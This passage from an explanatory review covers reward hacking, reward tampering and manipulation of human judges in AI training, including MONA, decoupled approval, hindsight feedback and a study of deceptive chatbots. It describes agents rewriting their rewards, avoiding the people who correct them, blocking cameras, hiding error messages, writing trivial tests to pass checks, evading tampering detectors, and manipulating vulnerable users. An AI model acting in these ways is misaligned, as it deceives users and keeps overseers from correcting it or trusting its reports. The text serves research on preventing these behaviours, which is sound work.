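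The growth was clear on short programming problems and on the promise task, but mixed on longer, more realistic programming exercises. When the researchers checked their method on a model they had deliberately trained to please users, the measurements still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They plausibly attribute this to weak training of that model, but the method might also be somewhat biased towards the grader. A constant bias would raise every measurement but would not explain why the gap grew during training.

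The paper also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which found internal signs that the model distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The model was therefore using that representation to earn some of its reward.

These findings are evidence against the expectation that trained models will seldom think about reward. Turner has conceded part of this, and now says that in 2022 he overlooked how much language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen existing thoughts about reward.

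But the findings don't meet his own definition, because the models haven't chosen reward over the task. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish a program still finishes it, and one that uses the grader's preferred quotation marks still writes working code. Højmark and colleagues also can't tell whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

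Even the weaker kind of reward-seeking can cause side effects. A model that acts on its predictions of what the grader rewards may protect the vase when it predicts that the grader will check for breakages, but break it when it predicts that the grader will check only for the cup.

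## Incentives to manipulate the judge

If a grader checks for a broken vase only by glancing at the floor, a robot can earn full marks by protecting the vase or by breaking it and sweeping the pieces under the rug. Whether training favours hiding the pieces depends on how the robot's actions can affect its score, and researchers can trace these effects with diagrams.

### Tracing the paths from an action to the score

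A causal influence diagram shows a system's decision as a square, its score as a diamond and everything else as circles, with arrows for cause and effect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes one for a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks. Another runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and a third from the opinions to the clicks, because posts can change what the user wants to click on.

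To see whether the system could gain by influencing a user's opinions, we can imagine changing the opinions but not the posts. Suppose the best policy shows inflammatory posts, and the angry user clicks on half of them. Now suppose the user sees the same posts but has the calm opinions that neutral posts would have produced. If the user would then click on only 30 per cent, the system has a control incentive on the user's opinions.

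Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when some path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the score. The user's original opinions affect the clicks too, but no arrow leads from the posts to them, so the system can't have a control incentive on them, whatever numbers are used in the model. When a path does exist, an incentive is possible but not certain, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be.

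The designer can remove the incentive to change the user's opinions by rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, rather than actual clicks. Making the user angry then doesn't increase the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would click on with those original preferences, so its training data mustn't reflect opinions that earlier posts had already changed.

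*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which it ties to an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns what the best policies could gain. A poorly trained system may never discover that gain, and a system with no incentive to change opinions may still change them by accident.

### The reward function, its inputs and the people who train it

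Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use these diagrams to study agents that interfere with their own rewards. In their running example, an agent on a grid should bring diamonds to a goal area and leave the rocks alone. Three kinds of interference are possible:

- **Altering the reward function.** Two stored numbers set the reward for each rock and each diamond, and the agent can change them by standing on certain tiles. An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and collects everything.
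- **Influencing the people who give feedback.** The stored numbers start out wrong, rewarding rocks, and a user corrects them if the agent passes by. An agent that wants to keep its rewards for rocks can avoid the user.
- **Corrupting the inputs.** In another version, the reward depends on what a camera shows, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens.

Any learned reward that a system can reach is vulnerable to the first kind of interference, in any domain. The domain matters more for the other two kinds because it determines what knowledge the judge needs.

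| What the reward scores | What the judge needs | What the system could gain by manipulating |
|---|---|---|
| State | A measurement of the result | Sensors and reports of the result |
| Action, in foresight | A proposal and a prediction of its effects | The overseer's expectations |
| Transition | Measurements before and after | Either measurement, for instance by making the vase look broken beforehand |
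| Trajectory | A record of the whole run | The record, or the judge's reading of it |

A reward on the whole history can penalize the agent for taping pictures to the lens, provided the record includes the taping, even though the final image is full of diamonds. But no reward function can penalize the agent after the agent has replaced it.

A designer can discourage an agent from replacing its reward function by having it evaluate plans with its current one. Rewriting the function then earns the agent nothing by itself. But an agent that foresees its own future behaviour still has a reason to prevent corrections, because once corrected it would stop pursuing its current goal. On the grid, this agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. If the agent instead plans as though its current function will always guide it, it has no reason to avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues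 note a drawback, which is that such an agent also won't protect its reward function from accidents.

### Scoring an action the system didn't take

The system may also be able to change the overseer's approval before training uses it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose a simple defence in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other. Training then uses the answer to adjust only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

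Suppose an agent can work, which the overseer rates at 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates at 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. Under ordinary training, working gets a rating of 1 and pressing the button gets 10. Under decoupled approval, the agent asks for a rating of an action chosen independently of the one it takes. If it presses the button half the time, it adds an average of 5 to the ratings of both actions. Working then averages 6 and pressing the button averages 5, so training favours working.

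The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ the true approval and $c$ the corruption. The average update to the policy $\pi$ is

$$E[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] = E[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] + E[c]\;E[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)]$$

The corruption depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of $k$, so it splits off as a separate factor. The factor multiplying it is zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1 and so can't all rise together.

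Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The feedback the agent receives depends on the distance between two blocks, which it can push around.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
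| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

(The approval figures are for policy-gradient training. With Q-learning, decoupling cut tampering from 26 to 12 per cent.) Most of the improvement came before decoupling, when the agent switched to approval and stopped planning beyond the next action. It then tampered only when the blocks lay on its way to the apples. Decoupling reduced the rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain by tampering, which presumably bumped into the blocks by accident.

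The detector's failure shows the risk of trying to catch manipulation instead of removing the incentive for it. The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. But an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

The approval in these experiments came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the overseer was nearly perfect. The proof also requires the corruption to affect every question equally. A button might do that, but persuasion often won't. If an assistant convinces its user that flattery is good for them, the user will rate flattery higher but may not raise their other ratings. The overseer also has to judge actions that nobody carried out, which is harder than judging what happened.

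### MONA

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, relies on the short planning horizon without the decoupling. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to choose the action with the highest immediate score:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the ordinary reward for the current step and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps never count towards the current action, so the agent's foresight has to come from the overseer, as in Christiano's proposal.

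MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are each necessary for the undesired high return, such as blocking a camera and then stealing. Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper states that when a MONA agent acts, it has a control incentive on the state its action immediately produces and on both parts of its current reward, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on all of them. The proof applies the path criterion. In ordinary training, arrows lead from the action through every later state to the later rewards, which all count toward the action's score. Under MONA, later rewards aren't part of that score, so no path through a later state reaches the score.

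The theorem doesn't remove the agent's incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad action look promising. It also describes what the agent could gain, so it doesn't guarantee what a trained model will do. For example, a model may take a step that looks good in itself but happens to set up a hack.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness and validity, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

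Suppose a model writes tests and then code, and a set of broad tests and a set of narrow tests are equally correct, so each earns 0.1. The code would pass 70 per cent of the broad tests but all of the narrow ones. Ordinary training adds the pass rate to the reward for writing the tests, so the narrow set earns 1.1 and the broad set 0.8. Under MONA, each set earns only 0.1, so the model has no incentive to make its tests easier.

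The ordinary model learned to write easier tests. After about 500 training steps, it answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and submitting code that returned the list unchanged. Later it often wrote code that returned a constant. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests. Both methods used the same judgments, so the difference came from whether the reward for code was also used to train the test writing.

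This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the setting was somewhat artificial. The prompt told the model it was a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve.

**Blocking a camera.** The second experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, and the task ended if a camera saw a box go in. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push both boxes into the hole and earn a reward of 2 instead of 1, minus 0.01 for each step.

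Agents that planned only one step ahead, with accurate approval, pushed in one box. As the planning horizon grew, more of them blocked the camera. In a version with neural networks, ordinary training ended with 91.5 per cent of runs hacking the reward and 7.7 per cent doing the task as intended. With MONA, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and it stopped doing so in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch, which shows that MONA can remove the behaviour as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

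The approval came from the value function of a policy that already did the task correctly. When the researchers removed the approval, short-sighted agents failed to do the task at all, and when they added noise to it, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. The experiment shows what good approval can achieve, but it doesn't show how a developer would get it.

In a third experiment, on loan applications, MONA also avoided a multi-step hack that ordinary training produced.

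### Where MONA's protection ends

MONA doesn't prevent manipulation within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognized each test input and returned the stored answer. The developer can make the steps small enough for a judge to evaluate reliably, but if the system is very capable, the judge might fail to evaluate even a short step reliably, such as a single persuasive message.

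Like other approval methods, MONA can reduce performance, but Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent needn't be limited to copying its overseer. If the approval equals the return that an expert would go on to get, an agent that maximizes the sum of immediate reward and approval does at least as well as the expert. It can improve on the expert's choice at each step, though it relies on the expert's estimate of what follows. Even so, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in 2025 not to use MONA for the systems of the time and to improve monitoring first.

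The protection fails when approval depends on observed results. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen model finished each task, and its result served as the approval for the first step. The agent still optimized only one step, but multi-step hacking came back because the agent learned to influence the frozen model instead of its own later behaviour.

Process supervision can create different incentives depending on how each step is scored. An overseer can score a step by predicting how useful it will be, or the score can be computed from sampled completions, as in Math-Shepherd. Suppose a model writes broad tests for a programming task, then completes the task eight times and passes every test in four of those attempts. When it writes narrow tests instead, it passes every test in all eight. The sampled scores are 0.5 for the broad tests and 1 for the narrow ones, so they reward writing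 narrow tests. Scoring steps from sampled completions therefore reintroduces the incentive that MONA was designed to remove.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer judges whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI continues.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes that forecast.
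4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result.
5. The AI finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The AI finishes the task in reality, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The fourth option is the first to use results, but the third can already cause trouble. Traders in a prediction market might correctly predict that a hack will score well and bid up its price, without anyone telling the overseer why.

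Independent evidence on this ranking is still thin. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast between 91.5 and 0.0 per cent, but it used the original experiment's released data and didn't replicate the experiment afresh. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with learned approval. Two simple classifiers estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the chance that it belonged to a hack, and the reward was the first estimate minus the second. The best version never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

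That agent had trained for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The classifiers also learned from examples of hacking, whereas MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody can recognize. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval would remain reliable under full training.

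### A judge who sees only part of the world

MONA removes the incentive to manipulate later results, but the system can still gain by looking good now. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for judges who compare runs without seeing everything that happened. In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A user who sees no error can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failed installation.

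Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, leaving the computer alone is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −10 because nobody knows to repair it. If the user sees no errors and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10 per cent chance that it hid a failure, the user scores the run at $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-10) = -1$. Hiding the failure therefore raises the score from −5 to −1 while lowering the true value from −5 to −10.

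In general, standard training from comparisons learns the return that the judge believes in, $G_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the true return $G$. Lang and colleagues split the difference into overestimation and underestimation:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

The apparent return of any run is then $G + E^+ - E^-$. If training produces a policy that is worse than the best policy but looks at least as good, it must have higher average overestimation, lower average underestimation, or both. Increasing overestimation is called deceptive inflation, as when the assistant hides its errors. Reducing underestimation can be overjustification, in which the system gives up some true return to make a good impression, as when an assistant fills the screen with unnecessary logs to prove that it did the work.

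The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation. A judge who knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly about it would not make these errors on average, but nobody has such a judge. If the designer knows what the judge can see and believes, the learning method can account for both. The comparisons then identify the true return up to a constant in some cases, but in others they leave so much ambiguity that the learned policy could be arbitrarily bad.

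Waiting for the results doesn't necessarily help this judge. If the assistant has redirected the error messages, the log will look just as clean next week. Waiting helps if it produces evidence that the assistant can't filter, such as whether the program opens when the user tries it.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that relying on a judge's foresight creates an opportunity for manipulation. Someone who rates advice as soon as a conversation ends has to predict how the advice will turn out, and the conversation has just influenced that prediction. They propose simulating the consequences and showing them to the judge before asking for a rating.

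The two ratings average the same utility $U$ over different beliefs:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = E_{s \sim \text{user's beliefs}}[U], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim \text{world model}}[U]$$

The world model is a separate simulation of what happens next, and the researchers keep the chatbot's claims out of it. A false claim can still affect what the user buys, but not how well the purchase works.

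They tested this on chatbots that advised shoppers, recommended restaurants or helped students choose courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, and the shopper had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 model would do scored 0.8.

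The chatbots were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the user, judged the conversations and simulated the consequences. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 examples for testing.

When the shop's chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. In one conversation, a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution, and this chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three televisions had it. The chatbot trained with simulated hindsight said that none did. With hindsight training, satisfaction and true value both rose, and true value ended above zero. An online study with human participants also found that hindsight training improved both. Chatbots trained with hindsight on only the shopping task also did better on general tests of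 truthfulness.

The result is persuasive for this kind of advice, where the important facts come out soon after the purchase. The simulation must still be accurate. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors don't harm honesty because they don't depend on what the chatbot says. But if the simulation always makes expensive televisions seem more satisfying than they are, the chatbot can earn higher ratings without lying by steering shoppers towards them.

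### Why the two sides disagree

The experiments on MONA and on hindsight don't contradict each other, because their systems could influence different things. The shopping chatbot could change the shopper's expectations but had no control over the television after the sale, so showing the judge the result kept the chatbot from gaining reward by changing those expectations. The agent on the grid could control the camera that reported the result, so the designers had to keep its influence on that report from affecting its reward.

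In discussing the hindsight proposal, Farquhar and colleagues class telling users what they want to hear as a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't claim to prevent. For future systems more capable than people, they would keep judging in foresight and reduce single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving the judges better help. They consider this safer because a wrong judgment of one step is easier to find than a strategy spread over many steps.

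That is plausible when the steps are small and the judge understands them. It is less convincing for advice, where one false sentence can cause all the harm and the judge may be unable to check it beforehand. But a more capable system will generally find more ways to affect the records that a hindsight judge relies on. Greater capability makes both judges easier to fool, so it doesn't determine which is safer.

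A developer has to ask whether the system can more easily influence the judge's expectations or the evidence of what happened. When the agent frees disk space by deleting folders, an auditor may be able to compare the disk with a backup on a machine the agent can't reach. In that case, judging afterward adds reliable information about what was lost. But if the agent can edit the backup, rewarding it for a clean comparison gives it a reason to edit it, and judging before it deletes anything is safer.

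Simulated hindsight falls between these cases. The chatbot can't tamper with a television that exists only in a simulation, and an agent can't gain by exploiting a real camera that the simulator leaves out. But an agent that itself carries out the rest of a long task inside the simulator can learn any multi-step hack the simulator allows. The shopping experiments mostly avoided this because the simulated user, not the chatbot, acted after the conversation ended.

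### When the system can change what people want

All of this assumes that people's preferences stay fixed and that the judge can be wrong only about the facts. A system that talks to someone every day might change what that person wants, and their later approval would then be sincere.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this with a set of possible reward functions for the person, $R_\theta(s,a,s')$. Here $\theta$ stands for the person's current values, which the AI's actions can change. The same transition can then have different rewards, depending on which values we use to judge it.

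Suppose somebody wants to spend less time watching videos and would rate a three-hour session at −2. After a month of a recommender system's suggestions, the same person enjoys such sessions and rates them at +3. If the later ratings count, the system gains by changing the person. Counting only the original ratings removes that incentive, but the same rule would stop a music teacher from helping a pupil to enjoy jazz the pupil now dislikes. A rule that accepts only changes approved by both the earlier and the later self would also rule out the lessons.

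*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight natural definitions of serving a person whose preferences change and can be influenced by the AI. Each may either permit undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical. This problem would remain even if the judge saw everything and predicted perfectly, because someone still has to decide which of the person's values count.

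MONA helps with part of this problem. A recommender trained on one step at a time gets no reward for making the user easier to please next month. Farquhar and colleagues note that rewarding predicted clicks, the fix in the earlier diagram, is a special case of their method with no reward from the environment. MONA still leaves an incentive to exploit whatever the user wants to hear now, because a single reply can do that and be rewarded immediately.

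In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly.

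Suppose honest replies earn a reward of 0.6 from every user, while manipulative replies earn 1 from the 2 per cent of users who are vulnerable and 0 from the rest. Honesty then averages 0.6, manipulating everyone averages 0.02, and manipulating only the vulnerable users while being honest with the rest averages 0.608. The gain over honesty is tiny, but ordinary training still pushes towards it. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

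That study used simulated users, so its results show what user feedback can teach a model but not how often deployed chatbots behave this way. Later work supports parts of the finding. In the shopping experiments, rewarding immediate satisfaction was enough to produce false claims, even without specially vulnerable users. OpenAI's o3, as described earlier, came to side more with its grader during training. When a company trains a model on thumbs-up ratings, the users are the graders, so the same tendency would lead the model to pursue high ratings even when this conflicts with users' interests.
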